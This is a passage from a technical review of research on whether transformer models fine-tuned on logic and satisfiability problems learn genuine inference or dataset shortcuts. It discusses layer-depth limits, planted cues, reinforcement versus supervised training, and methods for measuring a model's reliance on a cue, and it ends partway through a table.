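In another experiment, Schlegel and colleagues built contradictions with chains of a chosen length. For example, "Every artist is a beekeeper. Every beekeeper is a carpenter. Some artist is not a carpenter" has a chain of length two. They reversed one link to get a satisfiable problem that looks almost the same. After training on chains of length 2 to 6, RoBERTa scored 96% on a test with lengths up to 10, which looks like good evidence that it had learned to follow chains.

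The same model scored only 54% on random problems from the same fragment, about what it would get by always giving the more common answer. Yet the constructed training problems covered every type of contradiction the fragment allows, and most random contradictions are short. XLNet and Electra could not learn the constructed problems at all.

### More complex language

Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, repeated this kind of test with T5-large. Their experiments use models from 2023 or earlier. They fine-tuned T5 separately on five fragments, with 120,000 problems for each, all from regions where 35% to 65% of random problems are satisfiable. The simplest fragment requires little more than following chains. The most complex has sentences such as "Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him", and its problems can take exponential time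 to solve.

| Fragment | Trained on this fragment alone | Trained on all five (600,000 problems) | Trained on all five (120,000 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 88.3 | 86.7 | 74.1 |
| With relative clauses | 80.7 | 85.0 | 73.7 |
| With verbs | 79.5 | 83.7 | 69.5 |
| With verbs inside relative clauses | 75.1 | 83.3 | 68.6 |
| With pronouns | 70.1 | 82.2 | 68.0 |

T5's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 70.1% as the fragments became more complex, but joint training raised its score on the hardest fragment to 82.2%. T5 had the same number of layers both times, so much of the original gap must have come from the training data rather than from a limit on T5's capacity.

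Madusanka and colleagues suggest that joint training helped because contradictions in the complex fragments often depend on the simpler sentences. They acknowledge that this raises doubts about how hard the problems were, and that sampling near the critical region doesn't guarantee that each problem is hard.

They also tested the separately trained models on problems with more nouns and verbs than in training. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 71–75% on the simplest fragment and from 70.1% to 58–64% on the most complex one. Like the results on large food problems, these show limited generalisation but not its cause.

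Larger models without fine-tuning could also have trouble near the critical ratio. Hazra and colleagues turned 3-SAT problems with up to 10 variables into puzzles about choosing a menu that satisfies every guest. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on easy problems but scored only about 10% on hard ones. DeepSeek R1, an early 2025 model trained to reason at length, scored higher on the hard problems than the others did on the easy ones.

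### A shortcut or too few layers?

A model that has learned a sound procedure could still fail on large problems if it outputs only the answer, because its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can perform.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every satisfiability problem, however large. This holds even for Horn clauses, which include the "if … and … then" rules of SimpleLogic. But the theorem allows such a model to solve small problems perfectly.

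The theorem also concerns the worst case. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may be unable to solve some problems of a given kind and still be right about almost all of them. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why T5 was near chance at 50 variables.

The limit also depends on the type of rule. With one-condition rules, a layer can join stretches of a chain that earlier layers have found, so the length of chain a model can handle may grow exponentially with its number of layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers can solve such path-finding problems at any size even if their number of layers grows only very slowly with the length of the input. For Horn clauses, such slow growth would not be enough unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is wrong.

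If models fail because they have too few layers, they should make errors on questions that need many steps, and adding layers should help, while changing the training questions should not. If they fail because they learned a shortcut, they should also make errors on short questions from a new source, and changing the training data should have a large effect.

He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to work out the combined result of a sequence of operations, each acting on the result so far. Without written-out steps, the models were accurate only up to a certain sequence length, which grew with the number of layers.

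Several of the failures above don't seem to come from having too few layers. T5 scored 57.7% on hard RuleTaker problems with 5 to 7 variables, but over 95% on food problems of that size after training on them, so it had enough layers for problems of about that difficulty. A lack of layers also can't directly explain why models trained on long proofs failed on short ones, or why RoBERTa could follow constructed chains but not recognise short random contradictions. Nor can it directly explain why BERT failed on SimpleLogic, since the version with hand-set parameters solves those problems. T5's failure at 50 variables is ambiguous, because the problems became harder and longer at the same time and the number of layers never changed.

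### A procedure that stops near the training length

A model may also learn a genuine procedure that works only for problems about as long as those in training. The best example is *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), which trained small transformers from scratch to find the next step on a path through a network of one-way links. This is equivalent to finding a proof with rules that each have one condition. A problem's difficulty is its lookahead, the number of steps the model has to search ahead.

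Ordinary random networks rarely require more than one or two steps of lookahead, and a six-layer model trained on them did badly on longer searches. The researchers then generated equal numbers of problems at each lookahead and designed them to make shortcuts useless. A model trained on lookaheads up to 20 was nearly perfect on every test set. Another model with the same architecture, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, could also solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14 but not longer ones.

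Six layers were enough for 20 steps, so the second model's failure beyond 14 steps came from its training. But this failure doesn't show that the model relied on a surface cue. When the researchers reconstructed the computations inside models that had learned the task, they found that the models kept a set of reachable points for each point and extended these sets at every layer.

Larger networks were also harder to learn, even for models with more parameters. Replacing the links with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" produced a similar pattern.

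*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) found a similar limit in decoder-only models trained to write out a solver's steps. The models generalised well to new distributions of SAT problems of sizes seen in training, but only weakly to larger problems. A model that writes out its steps can perform many more of them in sequence, so a lack of layers is not an obvious explanation for this limit.

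A model that can run the same layers repeatedly allows a direct test of the layer explanation. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes a decoder-only transformer that repeats L layers R times, giving it an effective depth of L × R layers. Researchers can increase R after training without changing any parameters. If a failure disappears when R increases, the model had learned a usable procedure and needed more steps to complete it, since repeating a shortcut would not normally turn it into inference.

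*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, reports that looped transformers generalise to longer inputs substantially better than those with a fixed number of layers. This suggests that the fixed number of layers causes some failures on long problems. But looping also changes what a model learns in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running more steps.

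### How too few layers can lead to a shortcut

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found that the two explanations can be related. They trained transformers to decide which points in a network are connected by a path. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve any network where connected points are at most 3ᴸ links apart, because each layer can triple the distance covered. In experiments, an ordinary two-layer transformer had the same limit, which is 9 links.

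A two-layer transformer trained to tell which points in random 20-point networks are connected by a path was almost perfect on new networks of the same kind. It failed on nearly every network made of two separate chains of 10 points. No path in these chains has more than 9 links, so the model had enough layers to solve them. It had learned to rely on how many links each point has instead of tracing paths, since points with many links are usually connected in random networks.

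Ye and colleagues traced this shortcut to training networks that were too hard for the model. A two-layer model that traces paths will wrongly treat two points as unconnected if the path connecting them is longer than 9 links. Guessing from the number of links often gives the right answer on these networks, so training on them rewards guessing. When they removed these networks from the training data, the same two-layer transformer learned a method that also worked on the separate chains.

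In experiments with the simplified transformer, a small share of training networks beyond the limit did no harm. When trained only on networks well below the limit, the model failed to generalise to longer paths. It did best overall when its training problems went up to the limit but not past it.

Something similar may explain why models trained on long proofs failed on short ones. If the models could not follow many of the long proofs, training would have rewarded them for using cues common in those problems, and easy contradictions may lack those cues. Schlegel and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, having too few layers did contribute to the failure, because it made a shortcut the best available way to answer the training questions.

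## Do larger models and written-out reasoning remove the shortcuts?

If models use shortcuts because they can't carry out enough steps, larger models and written-out reasoning should both help. A larger model usually has more layers, and a model that writes out its steps can use the text of each step to work out the next. Recent evidence on both comes almost entirely from decoder-only models, so it applies to T5 only by analogy.

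### Problems with at most three steps

*There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs* (Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested answer-only models on problems that take at most three steps. Each premise is either a single fact or two statements joined by "or". The premises might be "Alice is not judgmental or Alice is sincere", "Alice is judgmental or Alice is timid" and "Alice is not timid". Since Alice is not timid, she must be judgmental, and therefore sincere. The model should answer yes if the premises prove the query and no otherwise.

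The researchers fine-tuned eight decoder-only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, roughly four to ten times as many as T5-Large. The 100,000 training problems had up to 50 premises each and were split evenly across depths 0 to 3, with equal numbers of yes and no answers at each depth.

One test set came from the same program. The other two came from simplified versions of Zhang and colleagues' Rule-Priority and Label-Priority generators, in which every rule has one condition. To match the training format, the researchers wrote the rules with "or", so "If hesitant, then spiky" became "Alice is not hesitant or Alice is spiky". The table shows the percentage of three-step problems that each model answered correctly, and it includes three models that the researchers did not fine-tune.

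| Model | Same program | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 94.4 | 90.0 | 78.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6 | 90.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.4 | 94.0 | 73.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 98.4 | 93.2 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.2 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 98.4 | 98.0 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 76.8 | 57.2 | 51.2 |
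| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, not fine-tuned | 63.6 | 56.4 | 47.6 |
| o3-mini, not fine-tuned | 98.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 |

Llama-3.2-3B lost 28 points on the Label-Priority problems and Qwen2.5-7B lost 23. These drops are like BERT's on SimpleLogic, even though the models are much larger and the problems much shorter.

The scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B barely changed on the other two test sets, although Ariyani and colleagues write that all the fine-tuned models did considerably worse on them. Each score comes from 250 problems, so a difference of a point or so could easily be due to chance.

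Model size explains part of the pattern. The three smallest models were among the four worst on Label-Priority problems, and the three best all have 8 billion parameters. But Qwen2.5-7B did worse than the smaller Gemma model, so pretraining or architectural details must matter too.

### Duplicated and reordered premises

Ariyani and colleagues looked for differences between the test sets that could explain the drops and found two that don't affect the logic. Some Label-Priority problems repeat a premise. In both the Rule-Priority and Label-Priority problems, all the single facts also come at the end of the list, while in the training problems they are scattered among the other premises.

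They tested the effect of each difference on Llama-3.1-8B, one of their best models. The table shows its accuracy over all four depths.

| Change to the premises | Same program | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Ten duplicates added | 98.0 | 93.2 | 94.9 |
| All premises shuffled | 98.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Single facts first | 97.7 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| Single facts first, ten duplicates added | 97.3 | 89.7 | 93.2 |

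Even a model that seemed to generalise almost perfectly lost about 10 points when the facts came first, and up to 14 at some depths. Duplicates lowered its scores by 4 to 6 points in the original order, but with the facts first they raised its Label-Priority score from 89.4% to 93.2%. The length that duplicates add therefore can't fully explain the drop in the original order.

Shuffling the premises lowered the score slightly even on problems from the program that generated the training data. Ariyani and colleagues attribute the drop to the way the program adds premises one at a time and discards any that contradict earlier ones. A single fact is more likely to cause a contradiction than an "or" sentence, so facts probably become less common later in the list. This unintended pattern was in all of the training data.

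Retraining Llama-3.1-8B on problems with up to ten duplicates made it less sensitive to them, although they still lowered its Label-Priority score. Training on problems with the facts in various positions reduced the differences between the orders, but the model then did worse on three-step Label-Priority problems than before.

### Do the best models rely on shortcuts?

Ariyani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models rely on shortcuts even for very simple problems. This is plausible for the models that lost 20 points or more on a new generator, but the effects of order and duplication don't show that Llama-3.1-8B relies on shortcuts. The position of the facts does not reveal the answer, so a model can be sensitive to it without using it as a cue. Because a decoder-only model can't look ahead, the same method of inference could work better with some orders than with others. A score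 of 89% is also high when half of the answers are yes and half are no.

A rewording test gives stronger evidence. The researchers replaced "Alice" with other names, and then the adjectives with colour names. Neither change mattered much, and the lowest score at any depth was 95.6%. They then rewrote the "or" sentences as rules, so that "Alice is noisy or Alice is cheerful" became "If Alice is not noisy then Alice is cheerful".

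| Steps | Same program | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 93.6 | 90.8 | 84.0 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 74.8 | 66.4 |
| 3 | 76.0 | 66.0 | 60.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on three-step Label-Priority problems fell from 98.0% to 60.8%. In those problems, the change should turn "Alice is not hesitant or Alice is spiky" back into "If Alice is hesitant then Alice is spiky", a form most people would find easier. The model's pretraining data must have included many "if" sentences, but fine-tuning had produced a method that depended on "or".

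That method may still have been a kind of inference. The model handled unfamiliar names and adjectives, and after the rewording its accuracy fell with each extra step, as it would if the model sometimes misread a rule and carried the mistake through the chain. But the test shows that the model had not learned to apply rules regardless of their form.

### Reasoning before answering

OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored at least 98% at every depth on all three test sets without any fine-tuning. When prompted to work step by step, its lowest score was 99.2%. Ariyani and colleagues trace its few remaining mistakes to the meanings of the adjectives. For instance, the model treated "podgy" and "overweight" as the same property and "lively" and "listless" as opposites, although all adjectives in the problems are meant to be unrelated.

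However, writing out the steps is not enough by itself. It raised GPT-4o's score on three-step Label-Priority problems from 51.2% to 65.6% but lowered its score on the Rule-Priority ones from 57.2% to 53.2%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B also writes out its reasoning but did no better than guessing on the Label-Priority problems. These models differ in too many ways to show why o3-mini did so much better.

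Varying the amount of reasoning in a single model is more informative. Jiang and Zhai (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each problem describes a line of 4 to 1,024 people in randomly ordered sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version rewords the sentences without changing their meaning, for example as "Bob is behind Amy". The table shows the percentage of correct answers to each version and how often the two answers agreed.

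| Reasoning effort | Original | Reworded | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

This is good evidence that written reasoning made the model more accurate and less sensitive to wording, because nothing else changed. It did not remove the sensitivity completely. On a separate set with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort got 94.0% of the original problems right but only 65.0% of the reworded ones. That set also presented the problems differently, so the extra length may not be the only cause.

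But these scores don't show that GPT-5.4 followed the chain, because, as Jiang and Zhai point out, the task has a shortcut. The person at the front of the line appears in only one premise, and always in front of someone, so a model can answer by finding a single sentence about either person in the question. The errors without written-out reasoning also can't be explained by too few layers for a long chain of inference, since the task didn't require one.

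### Order and wording still matter

In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models with 14 to 120 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. The problems again use sentences that join two statements with "or", but the model now has to decide whether the sentences can all be true together. If it answers yes, it must also specify which statements are true. Each setting has ten problems, each in six wordings.

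In the unsatisfiable problems, a chain of implications leads from some statement to its negation and another chain leads back. Qwen3-Next-80B got 100% of these problems right when they had 5 sentences and 76.7% when they had 100, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91.7% to 40.0%. Some answers counted as wrong because they ran over the length limit, which happened often with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, one of the smaller models.

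A yes-or-no score can be misleading on satisfiable problems. For one type with 50 sentences, GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered "satisfiable" every time, but only 8.3% of its answers included truth values that made every sentence true. A model that answers "satisfiable" whenever it has not found a contradiction would get the same perfect score. Llama-3.3-70B labeled 88.3% of the unsatisfiable problems satisfiable.

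Es-sebbani and colleagues repeated some of Ariyani and colleagues' changes with four of the models. Sentence order made a significant difference for every type of problem, although shuffling helped on one type. Adding irrelevant sentences usually lowered accuracy. Adding a copy of a 50-sentence set with new names made the problem about as hard as one with 100 different sentences, and the models rarely detected the repetition.

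Switching between six fixed sentence patterns had little effect on accuracy. But accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model rewrote each sentence as a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story. This drop is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the one on Ariyani and colleagues' "if" sentences, because the stories are longer and more indirect, and a model that inferred perfectly could still misread them.

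### Cues in the written steps

Written steps can also contain new cues, because a model can learn to use patterns in its own text that are unrelated to the rule it should follow.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted such cues in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained small six-layer transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. The transformers work from the inside out, getting 4, then 6 (the last digit of 16), then 7. They write every step into one long text, called a chain of thought.

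The researchers planted six cues in the training data, each of which always agreed with the correct answer. In one experiment, a value from deep inside the calculation equalled the final answer, so the model could copy it instead of finishing the calculation. In another, the answer depended on whether the last token was at an odd or even position in the text. The researchers then tested the models on expressions where the cue and the correct answer differed.

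On new problems like those in training, the models scored between 99.7% and 100%. When the cue was misleading, they scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and gave the answer the cue predicted in 69.7% to 99.3% of cases. This is unusually direct evidence of shortcuts, because the researchers knew each shortcut and could check that the errors matched it.

A "recursive" version of the model did much better, scoring between 86.0% and 99.7% on the misleading problems. It solves each subproblem in a fresh text and passes back only the result, so its input never includes the planted cue. The iterative version of ProofWriter similarly avoided some shortcuts by leaving the query out of T5's input.

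Yang and colleagues explain the result with a simple theory in which a model learns the shortest rule that fits its training data. The ordinary model can represent the correct rule, but if "copy this value" is shorter than "carry out the calculation" and both fit the data, it learns to copy.

They also prove a consequence that suggests a test. Suppose a learner has found a rule f that uses the whole text and is shorter than any rule that fits the data using only the subproblem. Then f must give a different answer for at least one training subproblem when that subproblem appears alone. Otherwise, f would be a rule that works on subproblems alone, and it would be shorter than the shortest such rule, which is a contradiction.

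In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 language models to write formal proofs, which a program checked step by step. The models often contradicted themselves by writing an invalid step that they correctly rejected when shown it by itself. T5's proofs in the ProofWriter experiments sometimes failed a similar check. Such contradictions could come from either a shortcut or a careless slip, and the test can't show which.

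The experiments with planted cues show that writing out steps doesn't prevent shortcuts, but they don't show that large reasoning models commonly take them. The cues were perfectly reliable in training, which natural cues rarely are, and the models were small, had no pretraining and did arithmetic instead of logic.

### Supervised and reinforcement training

Most current reasoning models are trained partly through reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem, a program rewards it if the final answer is right, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead learns to reproduce supplied answers.

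Reinforcement learning gives a model more freedom to find a method that works. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, a shortcut that gets every training question right gets the same reward as real inference, just as it reaches the same loss in supervised training.

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. A typical question asks where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, after a story in which people move the beans and leave the room. Zhong and colleagues first asked a language model to suggest shortcuts, then checked how well they worked. Four of eight popular datasets had serious shortcuts. On Hi-ToM, one simple rule, based on where the object was when a particular character left, got 95% of the questions right.

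They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on ExploreToM, one of the four flawed datasets, and tested it on Hi-ToM. The scores are percentages.

| Training | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Supervised | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement, with written reasoning | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| Reinforcement, answer only | 96.1 | 34.0 |

All three methods raised the score on the training dataset above 94% and made the model worse on the other dataset. The language models that graded the written reasoning also scored it lower than the untrained model's reasoning. Hi-ToM is not an ideal test because it has a shortcut of its own, so a high score on it would not show much. But the three methods gave nearly identical results, which makes it hard to blame supervised training for the shortcuts.

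The methods did differ on OpenToM, one of the datasets in which the researchers had found no shortcuts. Reinforcement with written reasoning scored 89.1%, supervised training 83.1% and reinforcement without written reasoning 78.7%, so the advantage came from combining reinforcement with written reasoning. After small edits that reversed the correct answer, the supervised model lost 17.1 points and the reasoning model 7.9. The reasoning model also improved on two datasets it had not trained on, by 2.9 and 9.0 points, while the supervised model gained 1.5 points on one and lost 10.7 on the other.

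The result on flawed data probably carries over to deduction, since the argument about rewards does not depend on the subject. It is less clear whether the gains on clean data would carry over, because some of the questions ask about a character's attitude, which can be likely given the story but not proven by it. The largest gain over supervised training in any category was on one such question type. The data is also "clean" only in the sense that one audit found no shortcuts, and JustLogic passed one audit before another found cues in it.

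### Memorisation and transfer in logic puzzles

*Logic-RL* (2025) compared the two kinds of training on deductive puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says "Oliver is not a knight" and Oliver says "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave". Zoey must be a knave whether Oliver is lying or telling the truth. Her claim is therefore false, so Oliver is a knight.

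The researchers changed puzzles from the training set by either swapping the order of the two statements, which leaves the answer the same, or replacing one of them. If Zoey instead says "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight", she is still a knave, but now Oliver must be one too. A model that has memorised the original puzzle will get this wrong. The researchers gave each model a memorisation score, which is higher when the model had solved more of the puzzles that it gets wrong after a change.

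Reinforcement training gave much higher accuracy on new puzzles than RFT, a form of supervised fine-tuning, when the two had similar memorisation scores. This suggests that reinforcement taught the model something beyond the particular puzzles it trained on. The result does not rule out shortcuts that work for a family of puzzles, because a model can use those without memorising individual puzzles.

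Jiang and Zhai found a similar difference when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordering problems. They left "in front of" and "behind" out of the training data and tested the model on them. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 100% on the relations it had trained on but barely improved on the new ones. Reinforcement learning transferred much better to the new relations.

| Training | New relation, original wording | New relation, reworded |
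|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 53.3 |
| Supervised (three versions) | 54.5–56.4 | 54.5–56.6 |
| Reinforcement | 81.2 | 75.1 |

The supervised result clearly shows that a perfect score can fail to carry over to another word for the same kind of relation. The comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement in general because, as Jiang and Zhai caution, the two methods used different data, objectives and amounts of training. The reward also included a bonus for giving consistent answers to different wordings, and the table shows the better of two reinforcement runs.

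The model may also have transferred well without learning to follow a chain. Looking up one sentence about a person in the question works for every relation, so the model may have learned a more general version of that shortcut. With 256 or more people, its answers to the two wordings agreed less often than expected by chance.

### Finding shortcuts during training

Researchers can also try to stop a model from learning from examples that encourage shortcuts. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, propose detecting these examples by their gradients. An example's gradient describes how changes to the model's parameters would affect the loss on that example, and training uses it to update them.

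The method treats a training example as suspicious if its gradient points in a different direction from the average gradient on a separate set of trusted examples, because learning from it would not help with those. It also treats an example as suspicious if most of its gradient comes from the final answer instead of the steps before it. The method combines these two signals into a score S and multiplies the example's influence on training by e^(−3S), so an example with a score of 0.5 has about 22% of its normal influence. It also removes part of the gradient from suspicious examples.

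Cao and colleagues tested the method on three artificial tasks. In the simplest, the model has to judge whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy rose from 68.8% with ordinary training to 92.5% with the method. On questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, it rose from 19.4% to 87.9%, while the best of the eleven other methods reached 54.6%.

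These are large gains, but the test was very favourable. The model had only 3.2 million parameters, and the researchers knew the shortcut in advance. They also had 500 trusted examples that all followed the true rule, a quarter as many as in the training set. With a real dataset, the hard part is getting examples that are free of cues nobody has noticed.

The training data was also unusual because 70% of the labels followed the shortcut rule, even when that made them wrong. For 6 + 1, for example, the shortcut gives yes although the sum is only 7. The method was therefore partly correcting bad labels. That is easier than finding a shortcut that always gives the right answer, as the cues in Yang and colleagues' experiments did.

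It was not especially good at detecting shortcut examples either. Its F1 score was 0.64, while simply flagging the examples on which the model was most confident scored 0.69. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from how it handled the examples it flagged.

### Current models on older and harder tests

Frontier models now solve many of the older deduction tests almost perfectly. *HyperLogic* (2026) reports three frontier models' scores on 200 questions from each of several benchmarks and on a new, harder set, HyperLogic-Base. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

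| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 100 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| SATBench | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| LogicBench | 87.0 | 81.0 | 77.5 |
| FOLIO | 85.0 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| Multi-LogiEval | 81.0 | 79.5 | 69.0 |
| HyperLogic-Base | 77.6 | 45.6 | 51.8 |

SATBench presents satisfiability problems as puzzles in ordinary language, so the scores near 98% are a big improvement over models from 2024 and early 2025, several of which did badly on Hazra and colleagues' hard menu puzzles. The FOLIO scores are harder to interpret because an audit cited in *HyperLogic* found that 42.5% of the dataset's logical translations were wrong, and correcting the labels changed models' scores by 11 to 23 points.

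A model can score high on a standard test and still be sensitive to wording. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of Gu and Chen's original questions right but was consistent across all versions of a question only 60.3% of the time. More reasoning effort raised its consistency to 85.4%, and o4-mini reached 96.9%. Extra effort made no overall difference for the larger GPT-5.4, because it did better on nested negations but worse on questions with words like "all" and "some". *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports that rewriting problems in a more convoluted but logically equivalent form lowered accuracy on every type of task tested, in one case by 86%.

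These results don't mean that the strongest models depend on the cues found in earlier datasets. GPT-5 solved SimpleLogic problems written in random strings, and GPT-5.5 lost little accuracy where JustLogic's cues mislead. Their failures are increasingly on problems that require a lot of careful work.

For HyperLogic-Base, students wrote the original problems in Chinese, and AI agents made them harder by adding conditions, exceptions and irrelevant details. Each problem has almost five questions on average, and a model must answer all of them correctly to get credit. GPT-5.6 Sol got 92.6% of the individual questions right. For each of the seven models tested, at least half the errors involved missing a possible case or including an impossible one. Most models missed possible cases much more often than they included impossible ones, which looks more like an incomplete search than an answer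 based on a cue.

The problems in a second set, HyperLogic-Hard, have too many possibilities for a model to list in its reasoning. No model got more than 16% of them right by reasoning alone. When the models could write and run code, Claude Opus 5 rose from 15.6% to 55.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.7% to 40.3%. Code can search through the possibilities, but the model must first translate thousands of characters of text into the right rules. Many of the remaining errors probably come from that translation.

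## What can each test prove?

Many of the experiments described so far compare a model's scores on questions where a cue works and questions where the cue fails. Simple arithmetic on these scores gives a rough estimate of how much the model relies on the cue.

### A cue that is right 90% of the time

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of True and False questions, and a cue gives the right label for 90% of them. A model that uses only this cue scores 90% on an in-distribution test. It scores 50% on a balanced test set, where the cue is right half the time, and 10% on a reversed set, where the cue is right 10% of the time. A model that applies the rules correctly scores 100% on all three.

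Most models probably fall somewhere in between. Let q be the share of questions on which a model applies the rules, and suppose it uses the cue for the rest. If the cue is right for a share a of the questions in a test set, the model's accuracy is

A = q + (1 − q)a

| Share of questions on which the model applies the rules | In-distribution (a = 0.9) | Balanced (a = 0.5) | Reversed (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
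| 0 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 93 | 65 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 80 | 64 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Rearranging the formula gives q = (A − a)/(1 − a). The in-distribution test estimates q poorly because a one-point error in A changes the estimate by 10 points. The same error changes it by 2 points on the balanced set and by about 1 on the reversed set.

### Estimating reliance on a cue from an ordinary test set

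The formula assumes that the model never makes a mistake when it applies the rules. If it applies them to a share q of the questions and gets only a share r of those right, its accuracy is qr + (1 − q) where the cue is right and qr where the cue is wrong. Whatever r is, the difference is 1 − q, the share of questions on which the model uses the cue.

For example, if a model scores 98% where the cue is right and 58% where it is wrong, the 40-point difference means it uses the cue for about 40% of questions. It answers the other 60% without the cue (q = 0.6) and gets about 97% of those right (r = 0.58/0.6).

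This method needs only a way to tell which questions the cue gets right, not a new dataset. But the cue may get few questions wrong. If it gets 90% of 1,000 test questions right, only 100 are left, and a score of 58% on those 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points.

The estimate also assumes that the two groups of questions are otherwise equally difficult, which was doubtful for JustLogic because the groups had different mixes of labels. It covers only one cue, too. If the model guesses or uses a different cue for some questions, those questions count towards q, so q is the most that the rules could account for.

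For *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) wrote 2,678 questions in which the premise and hypothesis differ by one word. "She is dancing" entails "She is moving", but adding "not" reverses the direction, so "She is not moving" entails "She is not dancing".

After fine-tuning on SNLI, BERT correctly answered 94.4% of the questions without "not" and 2.2% of those with it. Ignoring "not" gives the right answer in the first group and the wrong one in the second. The difference is 92 points, so BERT seems to have ignored the word about 92% of the time. Its overall accuracy was about 53%, which on its own would have looked like guessing.

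### Why contrast sets should be scored by pairs

When a task has two possible labels and an edit in a contrast set changes the label but not the cue, a model that uses only the cue gives the same answer before and after the edit. It therefore gets exactly one of the two questions right, scoring 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs. The table compares this with other ways of answering.

| How the model answers | Questions right | Pairs right |
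|---|---|---|
| Uses only the cue | 50 | 0 |
| Guesses | 50 | 25 |
| Applies the rules 60% of the time, otherwise uses the cue | 80 | 60 |
| Applies the rules 60% of the time, otherwise guesses | 80 | 64 |
| Always applies the rules | 100 | 100 |

The third row shows why pair scores are useful. In each pair, the cue and the rules both give the correct answer to one question, so the model gets that question right whichever it uses. It gets the whole pair right only if it applies the rules to the other question, so its pair score equals q.

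We can't work out the pair score from the question score. A model that gets 80% of the questions right could get from 60% to 80% of the pairs right, so researchers need to report both.

Pair scoring only detects cues that the edit leaves unchanged. Geiger and colleagues paired their questions by swapping the premise and hypothesis, which always changes the label. A model that looks only at which words appear across the two sentences would give both questions the same answer, so it would never get both right. But a model that ignores "not" would get both questions wrong when the sentences contain "not" and both right when they don't. To detect that error, the two questions in a pair have to differ in whether they contain "not".

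A logical paraphrase has the same label as the original, so a model that answers True to everything is perfectly consistent across paraphrases. A pair should therefore count as a success only if both answers are correct, and the test should include every label.

### Why failure is more informative than success

Schlegel and colleagues point out that a low score on a challenge set (a test that targets a suspected weakness) indicates that a model lacks an ability, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has the ability, since a shortcut may happen to work on the new questions.

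A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose we initially think a model is equally likely to have learned the rules or a shortcut, and that it has a 95% chance of passing the test if it learned the rules and a 30% chance if it learned a shortcut. If the model passes, the probability that it has learned the rules rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. If it fails, the probability falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.70), or about 7%.

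But this depends on the test being fair. If a model that has learned the rules would still fail 40% of the time, say because the format confuses it, then a failure lowers the probability that the model has learned them only to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.70), or 36%. Researchers must therefore rule out other causes before treating a failure as evidence of a shortcut.

| Other possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
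| Unfamiliar format | Count answers without a usable label separately, and train on a few easy questions in the new format |
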